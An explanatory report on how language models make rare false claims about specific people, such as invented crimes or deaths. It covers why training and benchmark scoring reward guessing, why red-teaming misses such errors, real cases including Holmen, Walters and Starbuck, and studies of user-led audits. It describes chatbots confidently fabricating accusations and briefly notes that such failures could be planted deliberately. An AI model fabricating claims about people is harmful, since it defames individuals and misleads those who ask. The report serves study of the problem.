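# Detecting rare AI errors about individuals through self-queries and user reports

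## Model errors that affect one person, and why standard tests miss them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements about real people. When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him, it falsely described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint over the answer and recounts the case in *AI hallucinations* (2025).

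A *targeted failure* is a model error confined to one person or a few, whether or not anyone intended it. The main example is a false claim about a named individual. Most of what follows concerns accidents, though someone could also plant such a failure in a model deliberately. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a *hallucination*, and a targeted failure is usually a hallucination that affects very few people. A model can have such a failure and still be accurate about everyone its developer checked.

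### Two meanings of "rare"

People who call these errors rare may have either of two quantities in mind.

*Prevalence* is the share of people about whom the model makes a given kind of error. If a model attributes a false criminal conviction to one person in 100,000, that is 50 people in a country of five million.

*Elicitation probability* is the chance that one answer to a given question shows the error. If asking "Who is this?" with the name of one of those 50 people produces the false conviction in one answer out of five, the elicitation probability is 0.2. Anyone who asks once then has a four-in-five chance of missing the error.

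An average error rate does not distinguish between a false claim that appears often about a few people and one that appears rarely about many. If the model has a false conviction for 50 residents, or 0.00001 of the population, and states it with probability 0.2 when asked about them, the chance of getting a false conviction from one question about a random resident is 0.00001 × 0.2, or two in a million. The average is the same if 500 residents are affected and the elicitation probability is 0.02. But in the first case, the neighbours and employers of those 50 people will see the false claim fairly often, while in the second, ten times as many people are affected and the claim appears in one of every fifty answers about them.

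The probability of eliciting an error also depends on how narrowly one defines it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The error "gives a wrong birthday" therefore appeared in all three attempts, while "gives 3 July" appeared in only one. Someone worried about a false accusation should count any invented crime, since the crime may change from one answer to the next.

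### Facts that barely appear in the training data

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, producing a *base model*. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Errors about individuals start in pretraining, for a statistical reason that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains.

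Their argument concerns *arbitrary* facts, which no rule determines, such as a birthday or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. (A model can in principle get *systematic* facts, such as sums, right by learning the rule.) The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the training collection contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of them are about a birthday that appears nowhere else in the collection. A standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, takes that 20% as the share of *future* birthday statements that will be about people the collection never covered.
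2. A *calibrated* model is one whose probabilities match real frequencies, like a forecaster for whom it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A calibrated model has to reserve about 20% of its probability for birthdays it never saw, because that is how often they occur in real text.
3. Nothing in the training data shows which of the unseen statements are true. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so almost all of the reserved probability falls on falsehoods.

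In the proof, a calibrated model errs on facts that are missing from the training data. Facts seen only once are used to estimate how much is missing, so the usual summary, that a calibrated model must err on facts it saw only once, is slightly off. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), a recent restatement, attributes hallucination to the long tail of the training data, where private people appear.

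Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". Their lower bound on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $sr$ is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers open to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibration. With $sr$ at 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the bound is about 19%, minus $\delta$. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the second term becomes 2 and the bound is negative, which tells us nothing about the error rate (Kalai and colleagues treat such questions separately). The bound is therefore much more relevant to "What is this person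 known for?" than to "Does this person have a conviction?"

The theorem has limits that matter to anyone monitoring a deployed assistant. It assumes training data free of falsehoods, so real error rates may be higher. On the other hand, it applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would not be calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an experiment that uses the same trade-off, reducing hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model in favour of facts it has learned well.

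*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a stronger impossibility claim, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know", which is a good answer when the question is about a private person.

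The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would invent a murder in particular. It predicts a rate of false statements across a whole class of facts, and most of those will be mundane, such as a wrong birthday or employer. Private people's names may appear online disproportionately in local news and court reports, which would bias the model's guesses toward crime, but this is a conjecture.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

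Post-training could teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

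They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess with a 30% chance of being right now loses about six points on average, and declining to answer scores better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the criticism to reward models, the automated graders that developers train on human ratings and use in post-training. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward models learn this preference.

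This argument about incentives establishes that guessing raises scores on these tests, but leaves open how much of that habit carries over to questions about private individuals, whom the ten benchmarks (mostly science, mathematics and code) hardly cover. Developers also train models directly to decline, with very uneven success. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 recent models one question about each of 4,685 people and things, and told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. Some models declined often, while others produced a confident-looking biography every time. Of the 128,349 answers that were not refusals, 43,831 (about a third) contained no specific true fact about the subject beyond what the question had supplied. That group includes answers that merely rephrased the question, so not all of them were fabrications.

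### How a model registers that it knows a name

The best-known evidence on what makes a model answer rather than decline comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers traced the internal activity of one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model declines by default. A group of internal features (patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept) pushes it toward "I can't answer" on any question from a user. When the question contains a familiar name, features for known entities become active and suppress that default.

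The researchers compared the basketball player Michael Jordan with "Michael Batkin", a name the model had no information about. The model declined to answer when asked which sport Batkin plays. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, it named sports anyway, including chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. The technical account on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher, it declined. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline for him too.

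If this explanation generalises, models are most likely to make false claims about people who are only slightly known. They decline to answer about complete strangers and are mostly accurate about celebrities, but a few mentions in the local press may make a name just familiar enough to switch the refusal off. However, the evidence comes from a few prompts on one model that is now old. The researchers needed unusually strong interventions to get their effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

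*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already identified similar internal directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, and strengthening the "known" direction made it hallucinate.

More recent studies suggest that models often have a good internal signal that something is unfamiliar but answer anyway. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four small Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Measurements of the models' internal activity before the first word of the answer separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (0.95 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or non-existent people, the models declined twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence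 answer and didn't offer the option to decline, so a leading assistant would probably do better.

In Brzezinka's test on famous athletes, even the largest of the four models got only 19 of 42 athletes entirely right under strict grading, which required five correct answers out of five. Cut-off answers explain part of this result, but the smaller models also often identified the athlete correctly and then added an achievement that never happened. The answer about Holmen similarly combined the real number of his children and his real home town with an invented crime.

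*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes how the signal gets lost. In ten models of modest size, components in earlier layers built up a push toward answering, and components in later layers opposed it, often too weakly. The net push still favoured answering on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions (11% to 41% across models). The account plausibly extends to questions about people, but this is untested, because the questions in the study were unanswerable for reasons such as missing context rather than an unknown name.

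Larger models can also tell subjects they know from ones they don't. Li and Shi gave three leading models pairs of subjects, one the model knew and one fictional, and asked which it knew more about. The models chose the fictional one in one of 684 comparisons. A model that can make this distinction has most of what it needs to decline questions about subjects it doesn't know.

### Namesakes, swapped roles and misread pages

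Some false claims are *namesake errors*, in which a model attaches facts about one person to another with the same or a similar name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on people in historical sources from the Mongol world. In five test items, two different people had identical names. Given only the names, every model scored zero out of five. Given the source passages, which included dates, relatives and political setting, one of the models resolved four and declined to judge the fifth. Five items is a tiny test, and nobody could have separated those people by name alone, but a bare "Who is this?" with a common name puts a model in the same position. Some of the most extreme fabrications that Li and Shi found were biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

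Models also confuse people's roles. A model may learn from text that a person is connected to an event without retaining what the person did there. The paper wrongly attributed to Karpathy is a mild case, since it was in his field but he didn't write it. *Errors From ChatGPT* (Lin, 2023) describes a fuller case. When Herb Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, asked ChatGPT about himself, it cited testimony he had supposedly given at a 2016 congressional hearing. The hearing took place, but the witnesses were other people. The same error could lead a model to describe a court reporter who has written about abuse and fraud for years as a defendant in those cases.

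Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which helps a good deal. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began to search for information about people. Search makes up for thin training data, but the model still has to work out whether a page concerns the right person and who did what, so it can confuse namesakes or swap people's roles even when it has the correct page. Models can also add things that a page does not contain. Kalai and Vempala note that models do this even when told to use only the supplied document, although such errors are not statistically inevitable, since the answer can be checked against the document. Sometimes the assistant does not search at all and answers from the model's memory.

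Models can also make unsupported claims about a user even when the user's name isn't given. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an imaginary user and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's flat. Between 35% and 49% of the models' claims about the user went beyond the evidence. Some of these tasks almost require invention, and the claims were not false public statements about a named person. The study is still relevant because an assistant with a memory of past conversations may mix such inferences into its answer when a user asks about themselves.

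### Why standard tests miss these errors

Before release, developers typically run benchmarks and organise *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail. Neither is likely to find the 50 affected people in the country of five million.

First, testers do not try the name. A random sample of 1,000 residents has about a 1% chance of including any of the 50. Test sets are seldom random samples, and they over-represent people with a public record, such as the medallists, academics and founders in Li and Shi's study.

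A tester who happened to ask about an affected person might not notice the error. Lin found the account of his own career so plausible that he had to ask himself whether he had given the testimony. He observed that anyone else would have needed a reason to request a citation and the patience to track it down. Testers can check answers against a reference, but none exists for most private people.

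Testers also sample too few answers. At an elicitation probability of 0.2, a single answer misses the error 80% of the time, and at 0.02 it misses 98% of the time. Asking each question many times multiplies the cost of a large test, so testers are tempted to cover more names and ask about each only once. On these figures, about one in 500 tests that ask one question about each of 1,000 random names would produce a single false conviction, and the tester might believe it.

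The person concerned is much better placed on the first two counts. A *self-query* is a question that a person asks a model about themselves. People make self-queries out of curiosity, as Holmen did, using names that no tester would think to include. They also know the facts of their own lives, such as whether they have been to prison. This helps most with gross falsehoods. Holmen did not need to look anything up, whereas Lin hesitated over a hearing he might have attended. But the person concerned has no advantage in the number of answers they see. At an elicitation probability of 0.2, four out of five affected people who ask once will see a harmless answer and be reassured.

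## How known false claims about individuals were discovered

People can usually recognise a false claim about themselves, but only after somebody asks the AI a question that prompts it. In publicly known cases, the questioner was often someone other than the subject of the claim, such as a journalist summarising a lawsuit or an opponent in an argument.

People discovered the known false claims about themselves in three ways. In a self-query, they asked an AI about themselves. In a third-party question, someone else asked and the person heard about the answer, usually as a warning. In a harm-first case, someone else asked and acted on the answer, and the person learned of the claim from the consequences, such as a cancelled event, a lost customer or a public attack.

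### Self-queries

Holmen's case is the clearest example. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reports that he typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" among other prompts in August 2024. He had no public profile. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the answer, which described him as someone who "gained attention due to a tragic event". In ChatGPT's story, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and he had been sentenced to 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder a third. The gap between the invented victims' ages was close to a real gap between his children's ages.

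Nobody knows how long ChatGPT had been producing this story, or how often. The complaint does not give the number of times Holmen asked, so the elicitation probability cannot be estimated from his case. When he complained to OpenAI, the company sent a template reply. In March 2025, seven months after Holmen asked his question, noyb took the case to the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. By then, ChatGPT had already stopped producing the murder story.

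Alexander Hanff, a privacy specialist, had avoided ChatGPT until a colleague posted the result of a self-query, which contained invented details. Hanff then tried one himself and described the result in *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* (The Register, 2023). He first asked, "Please tell me who is Alexander Hanff." The first three paragraphs of the answer gave a mostly accurate account of his career, but the fourth contained a false claim that he had died. When he asked for evidence, ChatGPT produced links to obituaries that had never existed. Several people who read his post asked the same thing and got similar answers. OpenAI had not replied to his letter when the article appeared.

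Hanff also reports that ChatGPT stopped calling him dead after several people told it he was alive. I am wary of attributing the change to those corrections, because a correction typed into one conversation does not normally change the answers in another.

 An update by OpenAI, or chance, would explain the change as well.

The case of Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, probably belongs here too. He became aware of false claims in 2023 while using Bard, an early Google chatbot, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Activist Robby Starbuck Sues Google Over Claims of False AI Info* (2025). Bard's answers tied him to Richard Spencer, a prominent white supremacist. According to his complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he discovered this in December 2023, and when he questioned Bard, it generated a statement that the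 falsehoods went back to October. The October date is very weak evidence, because a chatbot has no dependable record of its answers to other people and the same output included an apology from Google that, according to the complaint, Google never made.

Most self-queries turn up nothing so dramatic. A writer in Prospect asked ChatGPT for a biography many times and persuaded a group of friends to do the same. ChatGPT repeatedly said that the writer had a master's degree, usually from Harvard. It also said that several computer scientists had won Nobel prizes and that almost everyone had a spouse and two children, and it ended some glowing biographies with an early death. A few of these false claims would be awkward in a job application, but none is the kind that leads to a lawsuit.

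### Questions from other people

On 3 May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT replied several times that it could not help, so Riehl supplied a link (Clements, 2025, *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation*). ChatGPT then described a non-existent case in which the foundation's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of "defrauding and embezzling funds".

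Walters's brief, *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), gives the remaining details. ChatGPT described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, posts he never held, and claimed that he had manipulated bank statements to hide the theft. It also produced the full text of the invented complaint.

Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt the accusation. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, he sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. He called the founder, Alan Gottlieb, who called Walters on 5 May, so the claim reached its subject in two days. Only those three people saw it.

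Walters sued OpenAI, which defended the case by pointing to its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A Georgia court ruled in OpenAI's favour in May 2025, finding that Riehl had not believed the answer, that Walters had not shown negligence, and that Walters had conceded he suffered no actual damage. Walters did not appeal.

Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. If Walters had asked ChatGPT who he was, he might well have got an accurate biography, so a self-query might not have revealed the false claim.

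The same difficulty arises when someone asks about a category of people. The ABA Journal reports that in 2023 Eugene Volokh, a UCLA law professor who was researching ChatGPT, asked it for five examples of law professors who had sexually harassed someone, with quotations from newspapers. The answer included a claim that Jonathan Turley, another law professor, had harassed someone on a student trip to Alaska. The trip never happened, and the Washington Post article cited as the source did not exist. Volokh knew Turley and told him about the claim. Turley said in Fox News' *AI falsely accuses professor of sexual harassment, highlighting disinformation dangers* that three of the five stories were clearly false.

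In *ChatGPT Has a Sexual Harassment Problem*, the philosopher César Palacios-González describes trying variations on Volokh's question. He asked which British philosophers had faced accusations of sexual harassment, then changed the country or the discipline. ChatGPT's lists mixed people who had faced public accusations with people who had not. A colleague who asked a similar question got a different list, and nobody on it had faced a public accusation. When asked for more examples, ChatGPT produced more names with fabricated accusations. Several of the innocent people had published on sexual ethics, which looks like another case of a model linking a person to a subject and getting the person's role wrong.

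Palacios-González points out that this dependence on wording makes it very hard to find out whether ChatGPT will make such an accusation about you. His post also doesn't name the falsely accused philosophers, some of whom may never have learned that a third party discovered these errors about them.

Brian Hood was the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia when ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal on which he had in fact blown the whistle. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told him about the claim. In comments reported by the South China Morning Post, Hood said he heard about it from friends and colleagues. Neither account explains why they had asked ChatGPT about him, but he had won office only a few months earlier, so they may have been looking up their new mayor.

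### Harm before the person knew

In the summer of 2024 Starbuck was campaigning against the diversity policies of the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a Harley dealer in Vermont responded on 5 August by posting on X a screenshot from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. The answer said that Starbuck was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and that he "has been linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory". According to his complaint in *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never been charged with a crime.

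Starbuck's case is borderline for the harm-first group, because it began with a third party's question and the immediate damage was a hostile post that about 600 people viewed. But the dealer was using the claim against Starbuck, and nobody warned him. In the complaint, Starbuck also blames Meta AI for lost advertising and death threats. That is much harder to establish because he was already a controversial public figure.

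Starbuck then questioned Meta AI himself and got worse answers, including a claim that he had been arrested over the riot. He had never used it before, although he had known for eight months that another company's chatbot was producing false claims about him.

Over the following week, several other people got versions of the same story, some of which added that he had filmed inside the Capitol. The screenshot is the earliest known appearance of the claim, so nobody can tell how long Meta AI had been making it.

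Meta's response took months and did not work very well:

- On the day of the screenshot, Starbuck's lawyer sent Meta a letter demanding a correction. A reply from a Facebook support address treated the matter as something a user had posted, and suggested contacting that user.
- On 23 August Meta's lawyer announced "enhancements" and considered the matter closed.
- In December a relative and a colleague of Starbuck's still got the riot claim.
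- By April 2025 Meta AI's website was answering questions that named him with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now."

The block failed when Starbuck asked, without giving a name, who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and its next answer repeated the false claim about the riot. On 21 April a colleague tried the voice feature in Meta's apps and heard false claims that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and promoted Holocaust denial. Once again somebody else found the error, and Starbuck then confirmed it using a product he had never tried.

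Starbuck sued Meta on 29 April. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised publicly and conceded that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem", The Daily Signal reports. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucination.

### Blocked names

Users have also noticed other companies blocking names. In late 2024, people found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of printing the name "David Mayer". 404 Media reports that as theories about this spread, people noticed the same error for Turley and for Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor. According to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a survey of five disputes by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, an older version of ChatGPT also gave an error when asked about Hood.

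A block like this is easy to find because it appears whenever anyone types the name, but it makes later self-queries much less informative. The person sees an error message or a refusal and may conclude that the problem is over, even though an indirect question or a different product can still produce the claim, as happened to Starbuck. According to noyb, OpenAI said in an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth that it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

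### The cases side by side

In some cases, the available accounts don't show how the false claims were discovered. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out his allegations. In late May 2025, an Overview stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article didn't contain this claim. Another version added that he had murdered three women. Google apologised privately, but Keene alleges that an Overview repeated the life sentence claim in June 2026 and that others made different false claims as late as September. His amended complaint of October 2026 names several people who saw such results but doesn't make clear who saw them first.

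Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Losses that large suggest that customers may have alerted it to the claim, but 報新聞 does not report how the company found out. In another case, ChatGPT described a long-serving court reporter as a criminal by mixing him up with the cases he had covered. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* does not report how that error was discovered either.

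| Case | Who first saw the claim, and why they were asking | Route | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmen, ChatGPT, 2024 | Holmen, to see what ChatGPT had on him | Self-query | Complaint to Norwegian regulator, March 2025 |
| Hanff, ChatGPT, 2023 | Hanff, after seeing a colleague's self-query | Self-query | None known |
| Starbuck, Google's Bard, 2023 | Starbuck, while using Bard | Probably self-query | Judge refused to dismiss the suit, July 2026 |
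| Walters, ChatGPT, 2023 | A journalist, to summarise an unrelated lawsuit | Third-party question | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Turley, ChatGPT, 2023 | A fellow law professor, for research on ChatGPT | Third-party question | None known |
| Hood, ChatGPT, 2023 | Members of the public or friends, reason not stated | Third-party question | Hood dropped the case over its cost |
| Starbuck, Meta AI, 2024 | A motorcycle dealer in a public dispute with him | Harm first | Settled, August 2025 |
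| Keene, Google AI Overviews, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Part of the suit is going ahead |
| Wolf River Electric, Google AI Overviews, 2024 | Not stated, possibly customers | Not stated | Back in state court since January 2026, undecided |
| Court reporter, ChatGPT | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Why the cases give no detection rate

Self-queries uncovered the false claim in three of the seven cases where the route of discovery is known. They can work even for a serious accusation against someone with no public profile. However, three out of seven is not a reliable estimate of the share of errors that self-queries catch, or even of their share of all discoveries.

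The known cases leave out errors nobody has found, and estimating the number of those errors takes other data. The known cases also leave out affected people who asked about themselves, happened to get a harmless answer and thought no more about it.

The people in the table are also very unusual. Walters told the court that his radio programme reaches 1.2 million listeners in each quarter of an hour. Turley and Hanff write for the press, Starbuck has a large online following, and Hood was a mayor. Holmen is the only named individual with no public role, and a specialist legal organisation supported him. Even with worldwide press coverage, Hood did not go on with his case, and he told The Courier that he could not afford to spend tens of thousands of dollars on it. Someone with neither money nor an audience will usually complain to the company, if at all, and the public will never hear of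 it.

This affects how the known cases were discovered as well as how many there are. Strangers often ask chatbots about well-known people, and some will pass on what they see. Few people ask about a private individual, and those who do may be employers or landlords who turn the person down without saying why.

Defamation law filters the cases in the same direction, because a plaintiff has to show that the false statement reached somebody else. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists this among the elements of defamation in Delaware. Google tried to have the suit dismissed, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received the 22 false statements he listed from August to October 2025. Adams let the case continue, partly because Starbuck alleged that two strangers had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI. A person who finds an invented conviction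 through a self-query, and knows of nobody else who has seen it, has no such evidence. Holmen could complain because European data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate whether or not anyone has shared it.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 people discover a serious false claim about themselves through self-queries, and one in 100 of their cases becomes public. Another 20 people, mostly well known, learn of one from somebody else, and one in five of their cases becomes public. The public record would then contain two self-query cases and four third-party cases, even though ten times as many people had made their discovery through self-queries. The real figures could be very different, and the known cases are not enough to determine them.

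Known errors are probably also easier to elicit than typical ones. Several people reproduced the claims about Hanff and Starbuck within days, which made the claims easy to document, although people who got harmless answers had little reason to post those. If an error appears in one in fifty answers, the next person to ask will probably not see it, and the person who reported it will look mistaken.

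The cases are also poor evidence of how long errors last before anyone notices. Keene first complained within three days of the earliest date in his suit, and Starbuck learned of Meta AI's claim on the day of its first known appearance. But the first known appearance is usually the first one that somebody saved, and a model could have been producing the same answer for months to people who believed it.

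## What user-led audits have caught and missed

Each false claim in the known cases concerned one person, and usually one or two people discovered it. Larger groups of users have found faults in other systems by posting what they saw and testing one another's explanations. A *user-led audit* is an investigation of a system's faults by its ordinary users, alone or together. Most of the evidence on such audits comes from systems older and simpler than today's chatbots, such as software that crops photographs or calculates hotel ratings.

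### The argument for relying on users

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that everyday users find harms that formal audits overlook, even if they know nothing about how the algorithm works. Some faults appear only when people use a system in places and ways that its developers did not foresee. Auditors may also lack the background to recognise a harm or know where to look for one. Paying a crowd of testers does not fully solve this, because each tester works alone on a small task that somebody else designed. The paper cites a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, then learned after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

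Users know their own lives and communities, use the system in its normal setting and choose what to test. Shen and colleagues think users audit most effectively when they can talk to each other, since one user can then test another's guess.

Several of the 15 collected cases began when someone noticed how a system treated them. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, saw a Google ad that linked her name with an arrest record. The researcher Joy Buolamwini found that facial analysis software did not detect her face. David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, received an Apple Card credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's.

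Sweeney's experience comes closest to a self-query that turns up a false accusation. She then searched for many other names and found that the same fault affected many other people. Names associated with Black people brought up more arrest-record advertisements than names associated with white people.

### From noticing a fault to fixing it

Shen and colleagues divide a user-led audit into four stages: someone notices a fault, other people hear about it, users propose and test explanations, and ideally someone fixes it. Real audits often skip stages or go back and forth between them.

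The best-known example went through all four. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague. Twitter's software cropped the preview so that only Madland appeared, and it did so again when he flipped the picture. Other users ran their own tests. One put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the colours of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, might explain the result, so the tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but it apologised, and in May 2021 it stopped using the cropping algorithm.

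Many people took part, but most did very little. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 11,323 tweets about the cropping fault from 10,160 people, 94% of whom posted only once. Their classifier labelled 69% of the tweets as emotional reactions, about 10% (roughly 1,100 tweets) as evidence and 6% as hypotheses. Li and colleagues think the emotional reactions were useful too, because they drew the attention of journalists and the company. Activity peaked three days after Madland's post and then fell, but brief attention was enough for a fault that anyone could see immediately.

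Other audits in the two studies had more mixed results.

| System | What users reported | Did anyone confirm it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping, 2020 | Previews favoured white faces | Yes, researchers later measured a disparity | Twitter dropped the algorithm |
| Twitter cropping, 2019 | A preview cut off two women's heads but not the men's | Unclear | Very little at the time |
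| Yelp, from about 2011 | Good reviews disappeared after a business declined to advertise | No | Lawsuits failed |
| Booking.com | The lowest possible hotel rating was 2.5 out of 10 | Yes | The company later lowered the minimum to 1 |
| Apple Card, 2019 | Wives got lower credit limits than their husbands | No, a regulator found no illegal discrimination | Apple Card raised the limit in the first case |
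| Portrait AI, 2020 | An app that paints portraits made people of colour look white | Yes, the app's description admits it | No fix by the time Li and colleagues wrote |
| ImageNet Roulette, 2019 | An art project gave people racist and sexist labels | Yes, its makers built it to show this | About 600,000 images removed from the underlying collection |

In January 2019, 20 months before Madland's post, another Twitter user complained about the same cropping algorithm. Hardly anyone joined in, though the two users had followings of similar size. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but don't settle on one. Whether other users follow up on a valid observation seems to depend a good deal on luck and timing.

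The attention a suspected fault received was also a poor guide to whether it was real. Yelp was the subject of nearly 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, according to MuckRock's *Read nearly 700 FTC complaints regarding Yelp*. Shen and colleagues cite this source but call the complaints lawsuits. Fortune (2015) reports that the agency opened two inquiries and brought no case after either. The business owners may still have been right, but several hundred similar complaints did not confirm a fault. The Booking.com fault, by contrast, got little publicity, although any guest could check it by choosing the worst option for everything and seeing a score of 2.5.

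Users can also see a fault and not mention it. More than a million people installed Portrait AI's Android app, and Li and colleagues found 1,226 people tweeting about the case over 20 months. Most users posted their portraits with little comment on how the app changed people's faces.

Some people who do notice a fault work around it. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collected 96 documented cases of harmful algorithms and 169 responses by people who had no control over the algorithms. Some complained, sued or organised, while others changed what they typed. One person who expected Google Images to show heterosexual weddings searched for "lesbian wedding" from the start. This kind of workaround helps the user, but the company may never learn of the fault.

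These cases don't show how often user-led audits succeed. Shen and colleagues started from prominent cases they already knew and looked for more in the news and on social media, and Li and colleagues chose highly visible cases, so neither collection could have included audits that nobody noticed. Shen and colleagues also call their account of the stages of an audit "a set of untested assumptions".

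### How people search, and how they judge what they find

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) avoided part of this problem by watching people look for faults from the beginning. In late 2020 they recruited 23 people, chosen for their varied backgrounds. Each spent about an hour searching Google Images for biased results while thinking aloud, then spent 14 days keeping a diary of possible harms in any online system. Some of them later discussed a selection of the reports in four workshops.

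In the diaries, 22 people submitted 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. That is a high yield, but the researchers paid $5 a report, up to $30, had just spent an hour teaching participants what to look for, and encouraged them to send in cases they were unsure about. In 77 of the reports, slightly under half, the participant described the problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm.

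Personal experience strongly affected what participants noticed. One, who described herself as plus-size, noticed that pictures of a "group of people" lacked larger bodies. A bisexual participant wanted to see more female couples in the wedding pictures. Others drew on a partner's experience, a relative's diagnosis, films or the news. DeVos and colleagues conclude that an audit needs people with varied experiences, and that it may help to assign them to look for the faults they know about.

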